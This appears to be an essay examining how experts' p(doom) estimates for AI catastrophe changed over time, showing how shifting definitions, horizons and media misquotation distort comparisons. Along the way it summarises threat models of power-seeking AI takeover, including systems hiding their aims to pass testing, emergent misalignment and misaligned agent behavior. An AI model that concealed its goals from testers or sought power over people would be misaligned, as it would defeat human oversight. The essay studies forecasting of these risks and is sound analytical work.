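| Pause | One of the ways to survive | Not seen as realistic | 40% likely |
| Figure | About 33% | About 20% | 20% |

The fall from 33% to 20% halves the odds, from 1:2 to 1:4. Changes in the question explain little of it. In 2023 Alexander lowered his estimate to account for a possible slowdown, but in 2025 he made little or no such allowance. If he had ignored slowdowns in 2023 as well, his first figure would have been higher and the fall larger.

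The outcome Alexander was estimating did become narrower, at least by 2026, when he moved bioweapons and partial misalignment into the separate 30%. But this explains the whole fall from 33% to 20% only if about two fifths of the original 33% was for something other than AIs deliberately wiping us out. That is hard to believe, because the original essay was almost entirely about AIs that would deliberately wipe us out.

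He may also have started giving more weight to other people's views. In July 2023 he wrote about a forecasting tournament whose participants were much less worried than he was, and commenters at Astral Codex Ten quote him saying that the tournament might have been designed "to make me sweat". But by 2026 he said that outside opinion couldn't move him either way on alignment, because most specialists were more pessimistic than he was, most other people were more optimistic, and he gave the two groups about equal weight. His independent impression and his all-things-considered estimate should then be about the same.

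The best evidence for a real change is that he cited newer research as a reason for optimism. In 2026 he pointed to experiments, done after the 2023 essay, on "emergent misalignment", in which training a language model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it behave badly in many others. He takes this to mean that models have a general notion of good and evil, so training them to be good in some respects may make them good in others. In the 2025 interview he had also said he was "more hopeful than I used to be" because language models had turned out better than the game-playing agents that people once expected. But he didn't say when he became more hopeful, and he had already found language models reassuring in 2023.

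The fall from 33% to 20% probably reflects a change of mind, since the event Alexander was estimating stayed nearly the same and he had new reasons to think it less likely. The size of that change is much less certain. Alexander said in 2023 that he went "back and forth more than I can really justify", so he might have said 25% on another day that month, and the later 20% could mean anything from 15% to 25%.

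## Evan Hubinger's figure for extinction within a decade

On September 8, 2026, Evan Hubinger posted on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Alexander's 20%, by contrast, has no end date. In the following days, news reports changed the period, the number and the conditions of Hubinger's estimate, so a reader who relied on them could later mistake those differences for a change in his view.

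### What the three researchers wrote

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation started the exchange, had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, posted his own thread in a personal capacity.

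| Who | Outcome | Horizon | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI "could kill us all" | The end of the decade | None given |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years, to September 2036 | Above 10% |
| Marks | "Human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" | "The next few years" | None given |

Coxon and Marks were describing what AI developers believe could happen, and "could" is compatible with a probability of 1% or 50%. Only Hubinger gave a number, and "I personally think" marks it as his own estimate, not Anthropic's. The phrase may also mean that he had not adjusted the number for other people's opinions, but that reads a lot into the word "personally".

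GDN Online reported that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried that the technology might soon improve itself to the point of threatening humanity. That is consistent with his 10% figure, which covers the whole decade, but it means that most of the figure depends on AI that nobody has built yet. He gave no probability for the arrival of such AI. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that it arrives by September 2036, and sees little danger without it, his probability of extinction by then if it does arrive must be above about 20%. If he thinks its arrival is 80% likely, the minimum is about 12.5%.

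GDN Online also noted that he did not explain how AI might wipe people out. His remarks about alignment suggest that he had uncontrolled AI in mind, but his figure may also include extinction caused by people who use AI to make a weapon. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, argues that with an engineered virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and AI only makes it cheaper or more likely. Whether someone counts such deaths in a figure for extinction by AI may therefore depend on whether they accept this argument.

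### Why a higher earlier figure would not mean a fall

Hubinger's figure covers only human extinction within a decade, so it excludes extinction in 2040 and a takeover that leaves a few thousand people alive. He gave only a lower bound, so his actual estimate might be 11% or 40%.

Suppose a researcher said in 2023 that there was a 60% chance of AI ever causing an existential catastrophe. That 60% might have been divided as follows (the numbers are invented).

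| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction by September 2036 | 12% |
| Extinction after that | 13% |
| Humans survive but permanently lose control | 30% |
| Some other permanent loss, such as a worldwide dictatorship | 5% |
| **Existential catastrophe at any time** | **60%** |

In 2026 this researcher could write exactly what Hubinger wrote without having changed their mind, but a list of their p(doom) values would show a fall from 60% to 10%.

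AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* includes a gap this large. An anonymous researcher on a major lab's alignment team gives a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it causes permanent human disempowerment by then. The two figures add up to 110%, so the researcher must be counting at least some cases of extinction as disempowerment. If all cases of extinction are counted that way, the other 60 points are for futures in which people survive without control. An interviewer who asked this researcher about doom one year and extinction the next could report a drop of 60 points even if the researcher's views had not changed.

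Hubinger gave only a minimum, so comparing his statement with an earlier figure could show a rise more easily than a fall. Someone who once put existential catastrophe at any time at 5%, and now puts extinction by 2036 above 10%, must have become more worried, because extinction is a form of existential catastrophe. No earlier figure could strictly prove a fall, because "above 10%" has no upper limit. In practice, people who say "more than 10%" seldom mean 90%, so an earlier 90% would be good evidence of a fall if it was for extinction within the same decade, but not if it was for a broader outcome.

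### How the ten years became four

Coxon's deadline and Hubinger's were about six years apart, but reporters soon merged them. Axios opened its article by saying that all three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade", although it later quoted Hubinger's "next decade" correctly. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date and credited the result to Coxon, who had given no number. Chen's list of key points keeps the two statements separate.

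The Shendruk newsletter that restated Hubinger's claim as "by 2030" may have picked up the date in the same way. The phrase "within the decade" is easy to misread because it can mean either the next ten years or the years left before 2030. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) uses that phrase below its headline and "within the next decade" in the text. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* is one of the few accounts to point out that Hubinger's forecast covers a longer period than Coxon's warning.

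If the risk is exactly 10% over the ten years and spread evenly, only about 4 of those 10 percentage points fall before the end of 2030. The true share might be smaller, since Hubinger considers present models low-risk. The shortened version roughly doubles the risk he described, because a 10% risk by the end of 2030 would grow to about 22% by September 2036 if it continued at the same rate.

Other reports left the period out of their headlines. CBS News ran *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, and Slashdot ran *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), though Slashdot's summary gave the period. Someone who read only the headline would probably take the 10% to cover all future time, which makes Hubinger sound less worried than he is.

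### A lost "more than" and an added condition

The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, kept the ten years but changed Hubinger's "more than 10%" to "10%". If Hubinger said 15% next year, anyone relying on that headline would think his estimate had risen by half, even though he might have believed 15% all along.

Maxwell's summary also adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's reply to Coxon. This changes which futures the 10% refers to. If there is an even chance that companies adopt safeguards good enough to remove the danger, a 10% risk without safeguards is only a 5% risk overall, half of Hubinger's minimum. Maxwell probably saw the added words as a harmless clarification, and they are true in a loose sense, since nobody expects well-controlled AI to kill everyone.

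An explainer that Axios published the next day went further in the other direction. It said the researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade, a phrase that would cover even a one-in-a-billion chance.

### Side by side with other people's figures

The explainer warns that people mean different things by "doom" but lists several people's numbers together without stating what each of them meant. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction and lists Dario Amodei at 10–25% in a table under that definition. The second Axios article, which likened Amodei's figure to Hubinger's, did the same with Geoffrey Hinton's and Elon Musk's figures.

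Hubinger's 10% and Amodei's 25% don't show which of them is more worried. Amodei's figure is for things going "really, really badly", which covers a much wider set of outcomes than extinction, and it has no ten-year limit. Hubinger could easily have a higher figure than Amodei for the same outcome over the same period. So although Amodei runs the company, his higher number doesn't support what Marks wrote about more senior employees tending to be more concerned.

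A parenthesis is enough to widen the outcome Marks warns about from human extinction to anything "similarly bad." Benthall asks which outcomes that includes. The usual answer in this field would be permanent disempowerment or a permanent dystopia, and Benthall suggests something close to it when he discusses AI dominating humanity. Fortune (2026) quoted Marks on "human extinction" without the parenthesis, which made his warning look the same as Hubinger's. If Marks ever gives a probability for the full version, it should be higher than his probability of extinction alone, and readers who know only the shortened quotation will misread it.

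### Vitalik Buterin's pair of figures

In 2025 Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a 12% chance of doom, a broad outcome, and at least a 9% chance of human extinction by 2050, a narrower one. Earlier he had given only one figure at a time, about 10% in 2023 and slightly less in 2024.

The change between those first two years is unusually easy to interpret. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin reminded Buterin that he had put the chance of "a terrible outcome from AI, like extinction" at around 10%, and asked if he still would. Buterin said he had lowered it slightly, to 8% or 9%. He thought AI had improved less between March 2023 and March 2024 than in the year before, which made disaster within five years seem less likely to him.

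That reason is mostly about timing. Because the figure has no deadline, a slower approach lowers it only if people use the extra time well. Buterin gave some reasons to hope they would, since AI risk was no longer "an obscure nerd interest" and companies seemed somewhat more willing to go slowly. A drop of one or two points could be noise, but he was answering the same question and said his view had moved.

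The rise to 12% is harder to interpret. Faster progress after 2024 would be a natural reason for it, given why he had lowered his figure before, but it isn't clear that "doom" still meant the same thing. The outcome narrowed even within the 2024 interview. A few minutes after the first question, Wiblin was treating their similar figures as the probability of "rogue AI", and Buterin didn't object. PauseAI notes in its list of p(doom) values that Buterin's entry "specifically means AI takeover".

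The 2025 extinction figure does not exceed the 2025 doom figure, as consistency requires. The difference is at most three percentage points, which must cover every other kind of doom, including extinction after 2050 and any future in which people survive but permanently lose control.

Buterin's figures of 9% and 12% imply that everyone dying by 2050 accounts for at least three quarters of all doom. For the anonymous researcher in the AI Impacts interview, extinction makes up at most 29% of disempowerment by 2100. Buterin's share looks especially odd because he takes other bad endings seriously. He told Wiblin that he worried about AI creating a totalitarian world government, a "Big Brother from which there is no escape". If the 12% includes that outcome, it and every extinction after 2050 must together fit within the remaining three percentage points.

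Hubinger could defend the two figures by saying that he leaves dictatorship out of "doom", as PauseAI's note suggests. He would also have to think that a takeover is very likely to kill everyone and that most of the danger comes before 2050. Someone who expects superintelligence within a decade or two might well believe both.

I think the likelier explanation is that the numbers are rough.

If he might just as easily have said 15% for doom on another day, the share made up by extinction by 2050 falls from 75% to 60%, and rounding either number by five or six points would completely change how the two compare. The figures would be more useful if he gave both again. If he later said 20% for doom and still about 9% for extinction by 2050, the increase would have to come from extinction after 2050 or from bad futures that people survive. A p(doom) of 20% alone could not show this.

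## Joe Carlsmith's two figures for one defined event

Vitalik Buterin may not have meant the same thing by "doom" each time he gave a figure. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, was much clearer about what he meant, because he defined the event at length before estimating its probability. He put it at about 5% in April 2021 and had raised his estimate to more than 10% by May 2022, for the same event and end date.

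### The six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power over humans in unintended ways would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His estimate was about what he called APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they would gain from having power.

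Carlsmith split the path to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier premises are true. Multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance that all the premises hold.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
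| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

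Premises 3 and 5 lower the total most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before release, unless they hid their aims. On premise 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so damage on that scale falls far short of humans losing control.

The 5% is a minimum for the event Carlsmith defined, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, even if there were no strong incentive. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for cases like this, which makes 6–7%.

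### Why the rise is a belief revision

In a note added in May 2022, Carlsmith put his overall probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 above 10%. The outcome, cause and date had not changed, and neither figure was conditional on anyone building APS systems. The period left before 2070 was about a year shorter, which on its own should have lowered the figure slightly.

The two figures still differ slightly in scope, because the 5% covers only the six-premise route to the catastrophe, while the 2022 figure covers every route. The fairer starting point is therefore 6–7%. A rise from 7% to 10% increases the odds by roughly half, from about 1:13 to 1:9, whereas a rise from 5% to 10% more than doubles them.

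The change may reflect more than a passing mood. In 2021 Carlsmith said his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on how he felt and what he had been thinking about. The new figure is above that range, though perhaps only slightly, and he was still defending the change a year later.

Carlsmith also admitted that his premises were too imprecise for a prediction market. This imprecision is a bigger problem for comparing two people's answers than for comparing one person's, because, as he noted, a single person can keep their own interpretation in mind. He could still have come to read "permanently" or "catastrophe" differently without noticing, but nothing he wrote suggests that he did.

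It is much less clear how far the figure rose. The second figure, like Hubinger's, is only a lower bound, so the published note would still be correct if Carlsmith's estimate later went from 15% to 30%.

### Carlsmith's reasons

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith wrote that he had realized fairly soon after releasing the report that 5% was too low. He had put a 65% chance on APS systems by 2070, so his 5% implied a risk of about 8% if they arrived by then. He was therefore predicting that, faced with machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would be fine. When he imagined that situation, he expected to be much more frightened.

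He did not name any premise whose probability had changed, but the arithmetic narrows the possibilities. If he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and changed nothing else, the product would have risen only to about 8%. (Starting from 7%, he could just have passed 10% by becoming almost certain of feasibility, but his explanation is about the danger once such systems exist.) Only premises 3 and 5 could have doubled the product alone, and either would have had to rise from 40% to about 78%.

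Small increases in the first five premises, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, would also have given a total of 10%. None of these increases looks like a change of mind by itself, which may be why Carlsmith noticed the problem in the total.

Carlsmith also asked whether he had learned anything alarming enough to justify the rise. A consistent person should never think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double. If someone at 5% saw a 60% chance of later moving to 10%, their expected future probability would be at least 6%, so they should already be at 6% or more. By this rule, Carlsmith should have thought in 2021 that a doubling was less likely than not. He wrote that the evidence since then might have been surprisingly bad, or that he might have been "just wrong."

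Some increases in a risk estimate are predictable. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a boat on a river has an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers. Their risk of dying is 8%. If they don't see a "No waterfall" sign where one should be, the risk rises to 10%, as they had expected it probably would. In the same way, Carlsmith's 5% should have drifted toward 8% as APS systems came to look inevitable. Going beyond 8% required bad news about the danger itself, or a mistake in the original estimate.

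Carlsmith leaned toward thinking his earlier estimate had been a mistake. His move from 5% to over 10% is therefore a real revision, but poor evidence that AI became more dangerous between April 2021 and May 2022.

### The same premises in other hands

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the draft and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith published the results in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) and added to them later. The reviewers included the philosophers David Thorstad and David Wallace, the forecaster Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team.

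| Reviewer | AI feasible | Incentives | Alignment hard | Major damage | Humans disempowered | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
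| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a still higher estimate, above 77%, after merging the premises into three. His total is nearly four million times Thorstad's. A shared definition doesn't produce agreement, but it does show where people disagree. Thorstad thought APS systems more likely to be feasible than Carlsmith did. Most of the gap between their totals comes from their views on whether such systems would be hard to make safe and whether they could take over.

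Wallace and the engineer both reached a total of about 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that APS systems would arrive by 2070, but his other answers imply about a 17% chance of disaster if they did. The engineer was almost sure they would arrive and put the chance of disaster in that case at about 2.5%. If both became convinced that APS systems would arrive by 2070, Wallace's total should rise to about 17%, while the engineer's would hardly change.

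Some differences between estimates may come from misreading the question rather than from disagreement about AI. An anonymous computer scientist gave less than 0.1% to the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, but Carlsmith notes in his summary that this respondent may have misread the question.

Rohin Shah also tried the exercise and reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He then decided he had set premise 4 too low and moved to about 4%. Like Carlsmith's revision, this one kept the event fixed, but it was much smaller. The 9% Shah had reached in the earlier discussion of Ord's book covered misalignment at any time, so the lower figures don't show that his estimate fell.

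Thorstad's view has moved in the other direction. By 2023, according to Carlsmith's essay, he considered 0.00002% "too generous" and doubted that estimating the risk made much sense. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, still rejects the argument, which depends on a strong version of the claim that agents with very different goals would all find power useful. He thinks none of the leading defenses of that claim establishes a strong enough version.

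### Whether multiplication pulls the total down

Several reviewers objected to multiplying the premises' probabilities together. Yudkowsky calls the problem the multiple-stage fallacy. Most people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so the more premises there are, the lower the product. Someone who gives 90% to every step ends at 53% after six steps and 35% after ten, even if the ten steps describe the same scenario in smaller parts.

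Carlsmith acknowledged this difficulty and a related one, that people may not fully imagine a world where the earlier premises have come true. By premise 5, for instance, companies have released systems that did a trillion dollars of damage, despite strong reasons to avoid it. The people in charge in such a world are probably less competent than one would otherwise assume, and a reader who forgets this will overestimate their chances of recovering.

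In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number was much too low. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland objected to Carlsmith's framing of the problem as avoiding catastrophe, and preferred to ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Under Lifland's framing, the same method of multiplying conditional probabilities can raise the estimated risk. For example, if safety requires four things to go right, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones did, humanity has only a 41% chance of success.

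Carlsmith replied that using fewer premises is also risky because a single broad claim can hide several things that all have to happen. He tested his answer with a three-premise version, assigning probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He also rewrote the argument in terms of things going well and got about 95% for avoiding catastrophe. These checks are weak, as he partly conceded, because he was already used to the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

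One reader of the draft, with forecasting experience, defended the method on different grounds, arguing that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events and that listing the steps corrects for this. Sempere (2023) made a similar point in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*. Multiplying the steps' probabilities may give a low figure because the method is biased, or because the catastrophe requires several separate things to happen. He suggested giving some weight to each explanation, and leaned toward the second.

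Carlsmith's revision slightly supports the critics. He decided that 5% was too low by looking at what the total implied, which is how one would expect to discover an error in a long multiplication. He published no new set of premises with the 2022 figure, so some of the increase may come from judging the total directly instead of multiplying. Even then, the increase would be a change in the probability he gives to the same event.

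### The risks outside the definition

When Carlsmith posted the draft online, a reader asked for his estimate of total existential risk from AI. The reader worried that a narrow definition can lower the headline number by moving dangers into another category, which may give a false sense of security. Carlsmith's figure leaves out cases where AI gives power to the wrong people, and misalignment that does not involve seeking power. He told another reader that he was "definitely concerned" about misuse but had wanted to focus on misalignment.

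In his review, Lifland put the event in Carlsmith's report at 30% and any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35–40%, a gap of 5–10 percentage points. Calling Carlsmith's 5% his p(doom) likewise leaves out other AI catastrophes, so it understates his worry about AI as a whole. If Carlsmith had become far more afraid of an AI-assisted dictatorship between 2021 and 2022, neither of his figures would have shown it.

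### Statements since the update

In the 2023 essay, which still concerns the 2070 event, Carlsmith says he "more than doubled" his estimate soon after 2021. His later statements define the event more loosely. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gave a "double-digit" chance that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will wipe out humanity's whole future. He set no date and did not limit the cause to power-seeking.

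Someone whose beliefs had not changed since 2022 could have written the same, because the event is now broader and the earlier figure was already above 10%, and so could someone who had gone from 12% to 50%. But Carlsmith also said that working through the most promising plan he knew for making superintelligence safe had "increased my pessimism about the situation." This statement is better evidence of a further rise than the number is, though he did not say how large the rise was.

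In the March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith assumed that loss of control was worth taking seriously. The essay includes a simple model of two countries racing to build superintelligence, in which the chance of extinction is 50% if one country wins, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. Carlsmith invented these numbers to make a point about game theory, so adding the 50% to a list of Carlsmith's p(doom) figures would wrongly suggest a fivefold rise.

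## Three writers who explained why their figure moved

Carlsmith decided that his first figure had been a mistake. Daniel Kokotajlo, the LessWrong user Aorou and the blogger Liam Robins also changed their figures substantially and explained why. Kokotajlo cited events in the world, Aorou reported having used "doom" too broadly, and Robins decided that he had been wrong to shrink his estimate so much.

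### Kokotajlo's fall from 85% to 70%

In 2023, while working at OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote in an online discussion that he thought AI doom was 70% likely. A reader remembered him recently giving a figure of 85% and asked what had changed. Kokotajlo didn't dispute the 85%. He said he had thought hard about when AGI would arrive, but that his p(doom) was much more uncertain and unstable.

Most of his reasons concerned people's reactions to the danger. Hinton and Bengio had said publicly that they were worried. The public and elites had responded better than he expected to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute and to Yudkowsky's podcast interviews, although he thought both efforts were clumsy. The big AI companies were saying that superintelligence might come soon and might kill everyone. He also mentioned progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.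 This progress came nowhere near solving the problem, but it suggested that researchers were looking in the right places.

He had bad news too, such as a large AGI project at Google DeepMind, but he had already allowed for it. AI's abilities were advancing about as fast as he had predicted, so a change in his timeline explains none of the fall in his figure. This makes his case easier to interpret than Bengio's.

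Alarm among eminent scientists made Kokotajlo less pessimistic because it reduced the chance of a future in which the companies insist that AI is safe and governments believe them until it is too late. He already believed what the scientists were saying, so he learned little about AI from their alarm.

Another participant also thought that events were going better than expected, yet had become more pessimistic. This person had also ruled out some especially good futures, including one in which AI stalls below human level and one in which humanity handles the risk very competently. Kokotajlo had already dismissed those by 2021. The table uses invented numbers to show how the same news can move two people's estimates in opposite directions.

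| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Especially good futures (no doom) | 5% | 30% |
| Companies and governments deny the danger (certain doom) | 35% | 10% |
| Everything else (even chance of doom) | 60% | 60% |
| **p(doom) before the news** | **65%** | **40%** |
| **p(doom) once the news rules out the top two rows** | **50%** | **50%** |

Given the reasons Kokotajlo gave, a change of belief best explains why his figure moved, but nobody in the exchange defined the outcome that the 85% referred to. The 70% seems to have been his probability of an AI takeover, since he agreed in the same discussion that an AI that took over might well not kill us.

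### Kokotajlo's 70% since then

Kokotajlo gave a figure of 70% alongside Alexander in April 2025, though people also quote a range of 70–80% for that month. The 70% may have covered more outcomes than his earlier figure, since he seemed to count dictatorship and oligarchy as doom. If part of it was for rule by human oligarchs, his figure for AI takeover alone had fallen.

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's figure was 70% again. The episode notes for The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026) describe it as the chance that AI leads to human extinction. But Hamamoto (2026), in *Don't misread what the 70% means*, reports that Kokotajlo meant a catastrophe in which AI systems take control, and that he corrected himself during the interview to say extinction was only one possibility. If Hamamoto is right, Kokotajlo meant an event close to the one he had in mind in 2023, and his estimate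 had barely changed in three years.

Kokotajlo gave a much lower number later the same month. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A, his team's proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until about 2040. The 15% applies only if Plan A happens, and he and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance. Adding the 15% to a list of his p(doom) values would therefore make it look as if his estimate had fallen from 70%.

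If "total catastrophe" is the same event as the 70%, we can work out what he expects without Plan A:

- if Plan A has a 5% chance, (0.70 − 0.05 × 0.15) ÷ 0.95 ≈ 73%;
- if Plan A has a 20% chance, (0.70 − 0.20 × 0.15) ÷ 0.80 ≈ 84%.

Both are consistent with his statement in the same interview that losing control of AI is more likely than not under current race conditions.

### Aorou's correction after a week

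In September 2022, *Why Do AI Researchers Rate the Probability of Doom So Low?* (Aorou, 2022) put the probability of doom from AI at around 80% in the next 50 years. A week later, Aorou added a note lowering it to 20–40% over the same period. The drop is far bigger than Kokotajlo's, and by Aorou's account it did not reflect any change in their view of AI.

Aorou explains in the note that the 80% had covered any "Outcome I really don't like", whereas "doom" now meant only humanity being wiped out. If a few people own all the AI and everyone else has a terrible life with no chance of overthrowing them, "it's not doom" under the new definition. If Aorou still gave 80% to all awful outcomes, between 40 and 60 points of that were for futures that people survive.

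The definition may not explain the whole change, for two reasons. In the original post, Aorou would have been surprised if more than one world in five "made it out alive", which already sounds like an estimate of extinction. Then, a few days after posting but before the correction, Aorou read Carlsmith's report and noted that it made the same claims as the post but put the risk at only "more than 10%". Aorou had asked in the post why AI researchers' estimates were so low, and a much lower figure from someone who shared the post's premises could have pulled Aorou's own estimate down, though Aorou doesn't mention this as a reason.

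The original post also gave a 95% chance of doom if AI keeps getting better. Aorou didn't change that number in the correction, so anyone who quotes it today is using the definition that Aorou abandoned. If doom requires AI to keep improving, the original 80% and 95% imply about an 84% chance that it does (0.80 ÷ 0.95). Aorou said that AI didn't seem any less likely than before, so the 84% should still hold. Dividing the new range by 84% gives a 24–48% chance of extinction if AI keeps improving.

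### Robins's eleven claims

Liam Robins, then a mathematics student at George Washington University, calculated his p(doom) in June 2025 after a live debate with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. Shapira had listed eleven claims that contradict the case for doom and argued that anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one. Robins gave each claim a probability. He went through the list again 14 months later in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026).

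| Claim | 2025, as revised | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI isn't coming soon (by 2040) | 15% | 5% |
| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| 4. Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| 5 and 6. Humans will spot a misaligned AGI and stop it | 20% | 30% |
| 7. AI won't try to conquer the universe | 25% | 25% |
| 8. Aligning superintelligence is a tractable problem | 20% | 20% |
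| 9. Once we align it, we'll enjoy peace | 80% | 80% |
| 10. Misaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% |
| 11. Predicting AI doom is bad reasoning | No number | No number |

On the main route to doom, every claim except the ninth and eleventh turns out to be false. With the 2026 numbers, the chance of that is:

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.99 ≈ 0.33

Robins's estimates also imply about a 47% chance that superintelligence arrives and is aligned, good by nature, without ambitions of conquest, or physically harmless. He gives a 20% chance that we won't enjoy peace even then, which adds about 9 points. The two routes together give his independent impression of 42.22%, and the same method applied to the 2025 column gives his earlier 37.5%.

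Those 9 points need not involve anyone's death. When Robins explained the ninth claim in 2025, he discussed permanent totalitarian rule as well as war between rival AIs, yet he described his total as the chance that everyone would be dead. The 2025 figure included a similar number of these points, so the inconsistency hardly affects a comparison between the years.

The three changed rows partly cancel out. If we change them in order, greater confidence that AGI is coming adds 4.4 points, and less faith that intelligence brings goodness adds 5.0. Robins had become more hopeful that humans would catch a rogue AI in time, because several alarming but non-catastrophic incidents had made companies and officials pay attention. That subtracts 4.7 points, leaving a net rise of 4.7.

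### From 37.5% to about 3%

Robins thought 37.5% far too high to be his final answer, so in 2025 he multiplied it by three numbers to allow for evidence outside the list:

- 0.75, because past predictions of humanity's doom have all failed;
- 0.2, because superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, put the risk at around 0.12%;
- 0.6, because AI developers and senior officials seemed to think we would be fine.

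Together these adjustments cut the figure by a factor of eleven, from 37.5% to 3.38%. The first version of the article gave 2.76%, and its title carried that number until Robins revised it later in June. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a later conversation published by Shapira, Robins explains that an Anthropic paper on misaligned behavior by AI agents persuaded him to lower the chance that AGI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. That halved his probability for the seventh claim, from 50% to 25%, and raised the unadjusted figure from 30.6% to 37.5%. Because the adjustment was identical in both versions, the rise from 2.76% to 3.38% was a response to evidence about AI.

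Robins called the three multipliers Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence would be if doom were coming than if it were not. It should multiply the odds of doom, but Robins multiplied the probability. If he had applied the same three numbers to the odds, 37.5% would have fallen to about 5%.

Shapira objected more broadly that Robins had picked three considerations and could have picked others. For example, Earth has had several mass extinctions, which might justify a multiplier above 1. Robins replied that he hadn't chosen the factors to get a low number. But he had believed before doing any arithmetic that his p(doom) was between 1% and 5%, so he might not have kept multipliers that gave a figure outside that range.

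By the end of that conversation he had softened the three numbers to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which raised his p(doom) to 8%. Readers who compare only his two articles will miss this step, because in the 2026 article he measures the rise from 3.38%.

### Why Robins gave up most of the adjustment

A year later, Robins wrote that cutting his estimate by more than a factor of ten had been a mistake. He dropped the argument from failed prophecies for two reasons. First, most of those prophets were cranks or zealots, whereas many of the people worried about AI are leading experts on it, and the only comparable case he could think of was nuclear weapons. Second, nobody could look back on a human extinction, so the fact that we haven't had one is weak evidence against a future one.

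He also stopped being reassured by how calm developers and officials were, and called his earlier trust in that calm "incredibly politically naive". People can miss a danger, or see it and continue because they want AI's benefits or because their competitors won't stop.

He kept only the superforecasters. In a survey from May and June 2026, their median probability of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%. Robins gave them 60% of the weight and himself 40%, partly because they had badly underestimated AI before. They had put a 2.3% chance on AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. His all-things-considered estimate became:

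0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Like Hinton, Robins reports both kinds of estimate. Because he shows how he gets from one to the other, we can separate the two causes of the rise.

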